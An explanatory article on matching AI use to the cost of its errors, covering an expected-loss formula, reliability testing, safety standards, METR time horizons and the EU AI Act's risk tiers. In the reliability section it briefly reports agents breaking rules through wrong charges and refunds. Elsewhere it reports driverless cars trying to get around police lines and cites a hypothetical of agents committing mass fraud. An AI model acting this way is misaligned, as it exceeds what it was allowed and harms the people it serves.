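# Matching AI Deployment to the Cost of Errors

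## What does it mean to match an AI system's use to the cost of its mistakes?

AI systems sometimes produce wrong outputs, and the harm depends on what people do with those outputs. A wrong date from a chatbot can lose someone a point in a pub quiz, but in a patient's notes it can lead to the wrong treatment. Many of the rules for AI therefore depend on how much harm an error could do. The European Union's AI Act, medical device regulations and AI companies' usage policies for their customers all leave some uses largely free and place conditions or bans on others on this basis.

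Suppose an advertising agency uses a language model to draft adverts, a hospital ward uses the same model to advise on drug doses, and the model is right 98% of the time in both places. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026), a paper on AI in office work, calls a 2% rate of fabricated content acceptable in marketing copy but catastrophic in clinical notes. The paper asserts this without measuring anything, but few people would dispute it, and simple arithmetic shows where the difference comes from.

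### The expected loss of one use

The *error rate*, *p*, is the share of uses in which the output is wrong in a way that matters. The *catch rate*, *d*, is the share of those errors that someone notices and corrects before they do harm. The *error cost*, *c*, is the harm that follows if someone acts on a wrong output, whoever bears it. An error does damage only if it occurs and then slips past the checks, so the average loss per use is

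expected loss = *p*(1 − *d*)*c*

If each use also brings a benefit *b*, such as saved working time, the use is worthwhile only when *b* is larger than this loss. Rearranging gives a ceiling on the error rate:

*p* < *b* / ((1 − *d*)*c*)

If a model errs in 2% of uses and a reviewer catches 80% of the errors, 0.4% of outputs, or 1 in 250, are wrong and go unnoticed. If a bad advert costs £50 to withdraw and replace, the expected loss is £0.20 per use. If a dosing error costs £200,000 in injury, treatment and compensation, the expected loss is £800 per use. To reduce the dosing tool's expected loss to £0.20 with the same reviewer, the model could make only one error in 200,000 uses, instead of one in 50. Proving that a system errs so rarely is hard. A benefit of £5 per use would justify the advert tool at any error rate below 50%, but the dosing tool only at error rates below 1 in 8,000.

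Medical researchers used this kind of reasoning long before language models existed. *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a 2008 paper on judging diagnostic tests, gives the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. At 20% he is indifferent, so a 20% chance of missing a cancer must be as bad to him as an 80% chance of a needless biopsy. He therefore considers a missed cancer four times as bad as a needless biopsy. Someone who weighed the two harms differently would have a different threshold, so the same test result could lead them to a different decision.

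*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) applies the idea to the tests that developers use to compare models. It proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. At a threshold of 50% a wrong answer loses 1 point, and at 90% it loses 9. An ordinary accuracy score amounts to a threshold of zero, where a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know", so it contains no information about *c*. The paper acknowledges that an ideal penalty would reflect real-world harm, but calls that impractical because the harm varies with the problem, the application and the users.

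A model's reputation may not even be a good guide to *p*. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, tested four models on six kinds of document work from financial services. One model got 92.7% of all items right, but only 31.9% when reconciling an account balance with a list of transactions. For drug doses, the assumed 2% error rate looks too low. Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026), in *User Beware*, gave six freely available chatbots three cases of antibiotic dosing in patients with failing kidneys. The answers agreed with the investigators' reading of the medical literature 63% of the time on average, ranging from 28% to 94% between products. When the same person repeated the same question, the daily dose a chatbot recommended could vary by as much as 1000%. The tests date from July to September 2025, so newer models may well do better, and the cases were difficult enough that experts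 often give a range. The 63% is therefore not a general score for dosing, but it does show that a model's accuracy on one narrow task can differ greatly from its reputation.

The formula leaves out the cost of catching errors. In the formal model of *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a light check finds the obvious errors, while a deeper one costs more because it requires recomputing the answer or asking an expert. Correcting each error found adds a further cost. Together, these costs can offset most of the gain from using AI. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, an expert's own work cost $361 per task on average, and an expert's review of a model's attempt cost $86. Before review, GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than the expert. Once OpenAI included the costs of review and of redoing work that fell short, it was 1.18 times cheaper.

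How much review a tool needs depends partly on its design. Ahuja found that when a tool doesn't indicate its confidence, reviewers have no basis for skipping any of its output. When the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence, reviewers needed to check only 49% of the output, though in 3 of 20 set-ups more errors got through than Ahuja's 1% limit allowed.

### What the formula leaves out

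The errors in a given use are seldom equally bad, but a single value of *c* treats them as if they were. *Protocol-constrained AI enhances tacrolimus dosing accuracy in kidney transplant care* compared two versions of an AI tool for dosing tacrolimus, a drug that stops the body rejecting a transplanted organ. Better instructions cut the most serious class of error from 13.9% of cases to 1.0%. Wrong final doses fell much less, from 20.8% to 14.9%, so anyone looking only at that figure would have missed most of the improvement.

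The remedy is to calculate *p*(1 − *d*)*c* for each kind of error and add up the results. Rare, severe errors then tend to dominate the total. If 97 errors in 100 cost £50 each and the other 3 cost £200,000 each, those 3 account for over 99% of the expected loss. OpenAI's graders marked roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures on GDPval as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, but the test's cost comparison leaves such mistakes out. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that multiplying an extreme harm by a tiny probability can still give a small result, so that a system capable of that harm passes as a minimal risk.

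The formula also leaves out scale, because it describes a single use. A million adverts at £0.20 each come to £200,000, as much as one dosing error. Gasiola and colleagues observe that the probability of harm depends on whether one counts a single interaction or a year of interactions across all users. If 1 output in 250 is wrong and unnoticed, a given use has a 0.4% chance of going wrong, but the chance of at least one such error in a thousand independent uses is about 98%. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, reach more than 2 billion people. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of the 98,020 claims it examined. An unsupported claim may still be true, and most of the false ones are presumably harmless, but at that volume even a small harmful fraction affects many people. Growth in use can also outweigh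 better accuracy. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the case of an agency whose harmful approvals rise by half because its applications triple while its error rate halves.

It also matters whether a mistake can be undone. The agency can take down an advert, but nobody can take back a dose once it is in the patient. Under the formula, a thousand recoverable losses of £200 count the same as one permanent loss of £200,000, but most people would not treat them as equal. Irreversible actions also leave less time for a check to work. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that people have fewer chances to step in before a failure does harm when AI agents carry out actions themselves than when a chatbot only produces text.

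The definition of *c* counts harm to anyone, but the organisation making the decision may count only its own share. Suppose the hospital would pay £1,000 of the £200,000 and the patient and the public would bear the rest. The hospital's expected loss is then £4 per use. It has reason to go ahead if the benefit is £5, even though other people lose an average of £796 per use. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that competition makes this gap a general problem, because firms spend on checking in line with the liability they face and cut that spending to the feasible minimum as liability approaches zero.

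Different organisations' AI systems can also make the same mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, someone wrongly turned down by one organisation could try the next. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that they are related. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance, and the more accurate models overlapped more. The paper also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. When 20 firms each used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% of applicants got no interviews, whereas almost everyone would get at least one if the firms ranked people at random. All the firms used the same job description, and some of those applicants were probably a poor fit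 for it, so the 20% is not purely a measure of error. But a per-use average would be the same whether one person was rejected twenty times or twenty people were rejected once each.

Finally, some harms have no obvious price. Gasiola and colleagues note that the European Commission, when assessing the planned AI Act, said it could not express the effect on fundamental rights in money. Courts do sometimes set a sum. An EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully sent to a third country. But €400 probably doesn't measure what a person loses when an official body mishandles their data, and for freedom of expression or a fair trial, even a token figure is hard to defend. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking such harms by severity instead. This is a sensible way to compare harms without a common unit, but multiplying a rank by a probability has no clear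 meaning, because a rank is not an amount. Risk matrices, the grids of likelihood and severity that many organisations use to grade risks, have the same problem.

### The comparison with doing without

For the ward, the relevant comparison is between the model's expected loss of £800 per dose and the expected loss without the model, not the agency's £0.20. Suppose doctors working unaided get 3% of these doses wrong, under the same checks. Their expected loss is £1,200 per dose, so the model saves an average of £400 per dose. A rule that allowed only one error in 200,000 doses would exclude the model and leave patients worse off.

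The human error rate is sometimes very high. In *Effect of a Mobile App on Medication Errors*, a randomised trial from 2026, medical teams treated simulated cardiac arrests in children. The share of doses that were off by more than 10% was 36.2% with conventional methods and 15.5% with a dosing app. The app was ordinary software, not a language model, so the trial is evidence about the alternative to AI but doesn't support using AI. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* puts the cost of medication errors across whole health systems at up to $40 billion a year in the United States and £750 million in England.

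Humans do better on some other tasks. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* compared ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning and found 2.31 errors per record from GPT-5.1 and 1.38 from physicians. Most of the gap came from information the model left out. Fabrications, the errors language models are best known for, were about equally common in both.

Even equal error rates would not settle whether to use an AI system or a professional. Bengio and colleagues accept that professionals make mistakes too, but consider AI failures a distinct concern because they are novel, hard to predict and potentially large in scale, and because users tend to trust a confident-sounding answer. In the formula, *d* may be lower for the machine's errors than for a colleague's. When no professional is available, such as when someone has a worrying symptom at night and can't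 reach a doctor, the alternative is a guess or a delay, and nobody has measured the error rate of either.

### Grading uses and grading models

Different organisations hold the figures in the formula. The AI Act calls these organisations providers and deployers, and the European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines both terms. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system under its own authority, except in personal, non-professional activity, so the hospital is a deployer but a patient asking a chatbot at home is not. Providers can measure error rates on test tasks, but deployers are better placed to know who checks the output and what happens when the check fails.

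The *intended purpose* connects the two. It is the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. For software that does one thing, such as reading mammograms, the intended purpose largely determines the error cost. A *general-purpose tool*, such as a chatbot or an agent, can take on many tasks the provider never specified. Each use has its own error cost, and the provider may not know what most of them are.

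Regulators and companies have two main ways to respond. They can grade by use, setting obligations according to what someone is doing with the system, so that the adverts and the doses are treated differently. Or they can grade by capability, according to what the model could do in anyone's hands. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. Under each, a model that crosses a capability threshold triggers stronger security and tighter controls on release. Because capability is hard to measure, lawmakers have also taken the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", a danger that can spread widely through the products built on it, if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

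Grading by capability cannot distinguish the agency from the ward, because both use the same model. Grading by use can leave developers without responsibility for harm their models make possible. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the example of AI agents that commit 10,000 frauds in a day. Under rules on use, the police would pursue each fraud, but the developer whose model made them possible might face no consequence. The paper also objects that checking every use before it begins can burden firms across the economy, most of which build no AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) bases the choice on what the rules aim to do. Test results for a dangerous skill suit rules against misuse of that skill, while thresholds can also be based on a model's impact, such as its role in decisions about jobs, housing or health. The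 AI Act combines both approaches by listing high-risk uses and setting separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

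## How reliable must a system be before it is used where errors are costly?

The expected-loss formula gives each use a maximum error rate, such as 1 in 8,000 for the hospital's dosing tool. Engineers who build aircraft, chemical plants and cars have worked with such limits for decades. Setting a limit is much easier than showing that a system containing software stays within it.

### From severity to a failure rate

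Aviation has one of the strictest limits. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failures by the severity of their effects and sets a maximum probability per flight hour for each class.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Maximum rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 1 in 100,000 |
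| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 1 in a billion |

Each step up in severity cuts the permitted rate a hundredfold. That would keep the expected loss constant if each class were about a hundred times as bad as the next less severe one.

The International Federation of Airworthiness explains why the limit for each type of catastrophic failure is one per billion flight hours. Failures of aircraft systems accounted for about four accidents in every 10 million flight hours, and the aim was to have fewer than one. If a large aircraft has 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each can happen at only a hundredth of that target rate. The limit is less extreme than it sounds, because in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, it leaves about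 a 10% chance that a given catastrophic failure happens at least once.

Besides limiting the probability of failure, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and it generally won't accept a calculation as the only evidence. For some equipment it sets no probability limit. For evacuation equipment, for example, it asks for particular design features or specific demonstrations instead, because evacuations happen in so many different ways that it could not define suitable scenarios.

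IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, covers functions such as the emergency shutdown of a plant. It has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and engineers choose one after assessing the risk. According to an Engineers Ireland overview, a SIL 3 function may fail once in every 1,000 to 10,000 times it has to act, and a SIL 4 function once in every 10,000 to 100,000. The comparison with a dosing tool is rough, but the tool's ceiling of 1 in 8,000 falls within SIL 3. The 1 in 200,000 needed to make it as safe per use as the advert tool is stricter than SIL 4, the top level.

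ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars, grades a possible failure by combining three ratings. Severity is how badly the failure could injure someone, exposure is how often the car is in a situation where the failure would be dangerous, and controllability is how easily the driver or someone else could avoid the harm. A failure gets the highest grade, D, if it could kill someone in everyday driving and leaves the driver little chance to react. Controllability therefore plays much the same role as the catch rate in the formula, and a car without a driver loses most of that protection.

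### How much testing a low failure rate takes

If a system's error rate is *p*, the chance that it makes no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, testers who see no errors can rule out that value of *p* with 95% confidence. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

A run of 3,000 trials without an error therefore supports a claim of at most 1 error in 1,000. Showing a rate of at most 1 in 200,000 takes 600,000 error-free trials, or about 950,000 trials if one of them fails. A system that only just meets that limit, averaging one error in 200,000 uses, has a 5% chance of getting through 600,000 trials without an error. To have a 90% chance, its error rate would need to be nearly 30 times lower.

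In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Running one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Testing takes less time when a system receives few inputs and each can be tested quickly. If it receives one input a day and each takes a tenth of a second to test, the average for one copy falls to 1.3 years.

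A dosing tool is more like that slower system, and a language model can answer many test questions at once. But Butler and Finelli point out that testers must also check whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. An expert's review in OpenAI's GDPval test cost $86 on average, and at that rate 600,000 checks would cost about $52 million. Checking a dose should be quicker than checking a GDPval task, but even at £5 each, the checks would cost £3 million.

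Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that if all someone knows about a system is that it has run for some period without failing, there is an even chance that it will fail within another period of the same length. A thousand hours without a failure therefore give a 50% chance of another thousand, and a much lower chance of a million. Someone would need strong evidence from other sources to be confident of a million hours after a thousand-hour test, and Littlewood and Strigini found that such evidence was scarce for software.

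Finding and fixing errors helps less and less as a system improves. Littlewood and Strigini examined the test record of a command and control system from its 40th failure to its 130th. Total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the frequent faults early, and the remaining ones can be extremely rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so a clean record from before the fix is weaker evidence that the system is reliable after it.

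Using a second system to check the first is also less effective than it looks. If two models each erred independently in 2% of cases, both would be wrong in only 1 case in 2,500. Both 1993 papers reject this calculation for software. Littlewood and Strigini argue that an input that makes one program fail is probably difficult, so another program is more likely to fail on it too. Kim and colleagues found that when two language models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, so comparing their answers won't always expose the error.

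Since testing alone can't show such low rates, regulators also look at how engineers build the software. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible, so it allows "development assurance" instead, in which engineers write down what the system must do, check that the list is complete and verify that the design meets it. The worse the possible failure, the more rigorous this work has to be. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 also highly recommends statistical tests at SIL 4 but recognises that they can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

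Development assurance is hard to apply to a language model. The model's behaviour comes from training, so there is no complete list of what it should do with each input and no written design to check against such a list.

### Why a clean test says less about a language model

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, that testers can recognise a wrong answer, and that the system stays the same. All of these assumptions are harder to satisfy with language models.

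Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on where people use it, and that nobody knows how to use a result from one setting to predict reliability in another. A flight control program receives a known set of signals, but a chatbot receives whatever people type, including misspelled drug names, missing body weights and questions its testers never imagined. Even if a chatbot answers 600,000 questions from adult wards without an error, that is weak evidence of how reliable it would be in a children's ward.

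The answer key can also be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, but dropped 24 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them. If even 1% of the answers in a key are wrong, a perfect model will appear to fail one question in every hundred, so the test can't measure failure rates much lower than that. Some medical questions, such as those about antibiotic doses in *User Beware*, may have no single right answer.

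Errors also cluster on particular tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, reports GPT-5's results on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task therefore adds much less information than trying a new one. Suppose testers ask a model 1,000 dosing questions 600 times each. If the model's success depends entirely on the question, they have 1,000 independent trials, not 600,000. Even if the model makes no errors, the test rules out only error rates above 0.3%, or about 1 in 330.

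Finally, developers keep replacing their models, and past success is only weak evidence that a new version will be reliable. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has met its target *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If a developer's last nine models all met the hospital's limit, that would justify only 91% confidence that the tenth would too.

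### Reliability and average capability

A model can become more accurate on average without becoming more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure reliability separately from accuracy, using four categories from safety engineering: consistency when an agent repeats a task, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failures, and safety, meaning how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the results are.

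Their measure of consistent outcomes differs from accuracy. If *s* is the share of repeated runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, the task scores (2*s* − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Two agents can therefore both be right 90% of the time but score differently. One that always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails the tenth scores 1, while one that succeeds nine times out of ten on every task scores 0.64. An organisation can learn which task not to give the first agent, but the second could fail on any task.

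Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 remaining τ-bench tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves browsing the web and handling files. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some of the agents' software tools fail.

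Over those two years, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents often failed at tasks they had shown they could do, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded.

The newest models broke rules much less often, and serious violations were rare, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common kind. Newer models' stated confidence also came closer to their actual success rate, but this doesn't necessarily help a reviewer decide which answers to check. An agent that is right 70% of the time and always says it is 70% confident is perfectly calibrated, yet it reports the same confidence for right and wrong answers. Models got better at separating right answers from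 wrong ones on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the most recent got worse.

The study covers only two sets of tasks, and another language model judged the rule violations. It also can't show how often very rare failures occur. Five attempts at 26 tasks make 130 runs, so even a perfect score would be consistent with an error rate of up to 2.3%, or higher because runs of the same task are clustered. The study is useful for showing how agents fail. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the reliability an agent needs depends on how independently it acts. They say an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

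### What METR's time horizons leave open

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's *time horizon*, the best-known measure of AI agents' progress. METR times human experts on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from how long the humans took. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance is one half. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks. It was doubling about every 3.6 months.

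This is very fast progress, but a 50% horizon is little help in judging whether a system suits a use that can tolerate one failure in a thousand. METR also reports 80% horizons, which are much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, released in 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It says that this would take many more tasks, that they would have to be very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating 99.9% success at just one task length would take 3,000 different tasks without a failure, whereas *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) had 228 tasks of all lengths to work with.

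Extending METR's curve gives a rough idea of the gap. If a model with a 27-hour horizon had a curve shaped like GPT-5's, its horizon would be about 5 hours at 80% reliability, 6 minutes at 99% and 20 seconds at 99.9%. These figures are extrapolations, and there is good reason to doubt the curve's shape so far from the data. Fithian found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, which a simple curve doesn't capture.

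Under the same assumptions, raising the success rate from 50% to 99.9% at a fixed task length would take only about 12 doublings of the time horizon, or less than four years at the current pace. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

Even the 50% time horizon estimates are uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under different methods, but that a systematic error in the human task times could put the horizons off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

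The tasks also differ from most high-stakes work. METR's tasks are well specified and mostly easy to score automatically, and METR found that agents did worse on messier ones. Its November update included some tasks that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. More fundamentally, the horizon is based on task length, which has no fixed relation to the harm an error can do. For example, a doctor may need only two minutes to work out a dose, but a mistake could kill the patient.

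### Learning from real use

A system that replaces error-prone people can reduce harm without being nearly perfect, as Littlewood and Strigini note of robotic surgery. Showing that the system is safer than those people also takes less evidence if the failures are common enough to count.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has collected that kind of evidence. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to that June, and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo did the analysis itself, and the result depends on how it chose the comparison. But the difference is large, and injury crashes are frequent enough for 270 million miles to be a meaningful test. They are also easy to detect, whereas a wrong answer in Google's AI Overviews usually leaves no record of what the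 reader did with it.

Even Waymo's mileage is too small to measure rarer harms well. If a type of accident had never happened in 270 million miles, the 3/*n* rule would put its rate below about one in 90 million miles. People die on American roads at roughly that rate, so even a record with no deaths would barely show that the cars were less deadly than human drivers.

An average over all those miles can also hide problems in unusual situations. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. A week later, its cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, where the restriction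 did not apply.

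## How does the EU AI Act sort AI uses by risk?

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, sorts AI systems into groups, mostly by what people use them for, and sets different duties for each group. Unlike aviation regulators, it does not set a maximum rate for each class of failure.

| Group | Example | Consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices (Article 5) | Inferring workers' emotions | Prohibition | 2 February 2025, with two additions on 2 December 2026 |
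| AI in regulated products (Article 6(1), Annex I) | Safety software in a lift | High-risk requirements | 2 August 2028 |
| Listed uses (Article 6(2), Annex III) | Ranking job applicants | High-risk requirements | 2 December 2027 |
| Uses that could deceive people (Article 50) | A customer service chatbot | Disclosure | 2 August 2026 |
| Everything else | A spam filter | Voluntary codes of conduct | – |

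Under the Act, the advertising agency would have few obligations. The hospital's dosing tool would be high-risk only under the rules for products, as a medical device that needs an independent assessment, because it is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

### Banned practices

Article 5 bans some practices. Companies and public bodies may not, for example, use AI to manipulate people in ways likely to cause them significant harm, predict crimes from someone's personality alone, or build face recognition databases by collecting photos indiscriminately from the internet. Police may use live face recognition in public places only in a few situations, such as a search for a missing person.

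A system's purpose can decide whether a ban applies. Employers may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the permitted uses are still too intrusive, and that only their worthwhile purpose moves them from banned to high-risk.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, added two bans that took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Most of the Act depends on what a provider intends its system to do, but a provider can break these bans without intending its system to produce such material. This happens if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get the material from the system without significant technical changes, and the safeguards against this are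 inadequate. A deployer breaks the bans only by using a system to produce such material.

### AI in regulated products

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions. It must be a product covered by the EU laws in Annex I, such as those on lifts, toys and medical devices, or a safety component of one. The product must also require a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check by an independent body before sale. The Act thus relies on lawmakers' earlier judgements about how dangerous each type of product is. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) say the aim is to cover only AI that affects a product's safety and to spare low-risk products the burden.

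The European Parliament and Council narrowed the definition of a safety component in 2026. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The second test is the closest the Act comes to classifying systems directly by the harm an error would cause. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance doesn't count unless it meets that test. In a lift, a program that plans the stops to shorten waiting times would normally be outside the definition, but it would count if its failure could injure someone. A program that decides when the doors may close would be inside the definition.

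Cars, aircraft and trains are in a separate part of Annex I. AI in these products can be high-risk, but almost none of the Act applies to it directly. Instead, lawmakers are supposed to write matching requirements into the laws for each type of vehicle. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council moved machinery into the same part of the annex so that manufacturers wouldn't face two overlapping laws. The Commission, the EU's executive, must now add equivalent AI requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028.

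### Listed uses and their exceptions

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed within each area are high-risk. For example, the essential services area lists pricing for life and health insurance but not for car insurance.

The provider decides whether its system's intended purpose falls within a listed use, and national authorities supervise that decision. The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026 to help with this. The guidelines contain many worked examples but are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. There was no sign of a final version of the guidelines by early December 2026.

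A system with a listed use can still avoid high-risk status. The European Commission's text of *Article 6* gives four conditions, and the system must meet at least one of them. The examples here come mostly from the Act's own introduction:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications.
- It improves the result of work a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter.
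- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. An example is a program that checks whether a teacher's marks depart from the teacher's usual pattern.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating documents.

A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if one of these exceptions would otherwise apply. Profiling means automatically processing someone's personal data to evaluate them, for example to predict how well they will do a job.

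The draft guidelines interpret the exceptions narrowly, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), an article on the legal blog Data Protection Report, adds that the Commission appears to allow no general exemption for systems that pose little risk. If that is right, a provider can't avoid high-risk status just by showing that its system almost never makes mistakes. Gasiola and colleagues seem to read the Act less strictly. They treat the four conditions as signs that a system poses no significant risk, and note that the Act gives no general criteria for deciding whether a system meets that standard.

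A provider that relies on an exception must write down its reasoning before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council kept the registration requirement but shortened the form, so providers no longer have to summarize why they consider the system not to be high-risk. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but the public will see only which exception the provider has claimed.

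### Three programs for handling CVs

Suppose a company sells three programs to recruiters. One puts CVs into a standard layout, another summarises each CV, and a third ranks the candidates. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, so each program is high-risk unless an exception applies.

The reformatting program probably qualifies for the exception for narrow procedural tasks. The law firm Freshfields lists converting unstructured data into structured data as an example of such a task, and the program does this when it moves the contents of a CV into fixed fields.

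The ranking program does not qualify for such an exception. One of the European Commission's examples is a tool that scores candidates, labels them as a high or low fit and lists, for instance, the top five. Recruiters can override it, but the Commission still considers it high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision. It could, for example, rank candidates with disabilities low. The tool also evaluates people using their personal data, so the rule on profiling would prevent any exception.

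The summarising program is harder to classify. The provider could describe its work as preparatory, but a recruiter with 500 applications may read only the summaries, in which case anything the program omits cannot affect the decision. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* interprets the draft's test as whether a system materially influences the decision, even if a person formally makes it. A program that lists every candidate's jobs and qualifications in the same order might therefore qualify for an exception, but one that describes a candidate as "a strong communicator with limited experience" is evaluating the person, which is probably profiling.

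Under the draft, having a person make the final decision counts for little. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's task is narrow, preparatory or an improvement to finished human work. A high catch rate in the expected-loss formula does not by itself move a system out of the high-risk group. Human oversight is one of the duties that come with high-risk status.

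Selling the programs together could also change their status. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Commission would assess components that jointly influence a decision as a single system, so that providers can't avoid the rules by splitting a product into harmless-looking parts. A reformatting program that feeds its output to the ranking program might therefore lose its exception. Freshfields notes that a procedural component can stay outside the high-risk group only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

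Even on its own, the reformatting program can make serious errors. If it drops a qualification from 1% of CVs in a pool of 2,000, it affects 20 people, some of whom may miss an interview without anyone knowing why. The exceptions depend on a program's part in the decision, which is only a rough guide to how much harm its errors do.

### What high-risk status requires

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, use suitable data to train and test it, and prepare technical documentation. The system must keep logs, come with instructions and let people oversee it. It must also be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. After the sale, the provider must monitor the system's performance and report serious incidents.

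Deployers must also follow the instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it works. Before using most listed systems, public bodies must assess the possible effects on people's fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment. Banks that use AI to score borrowers and insurers that use it to price life or health cover must do the same.

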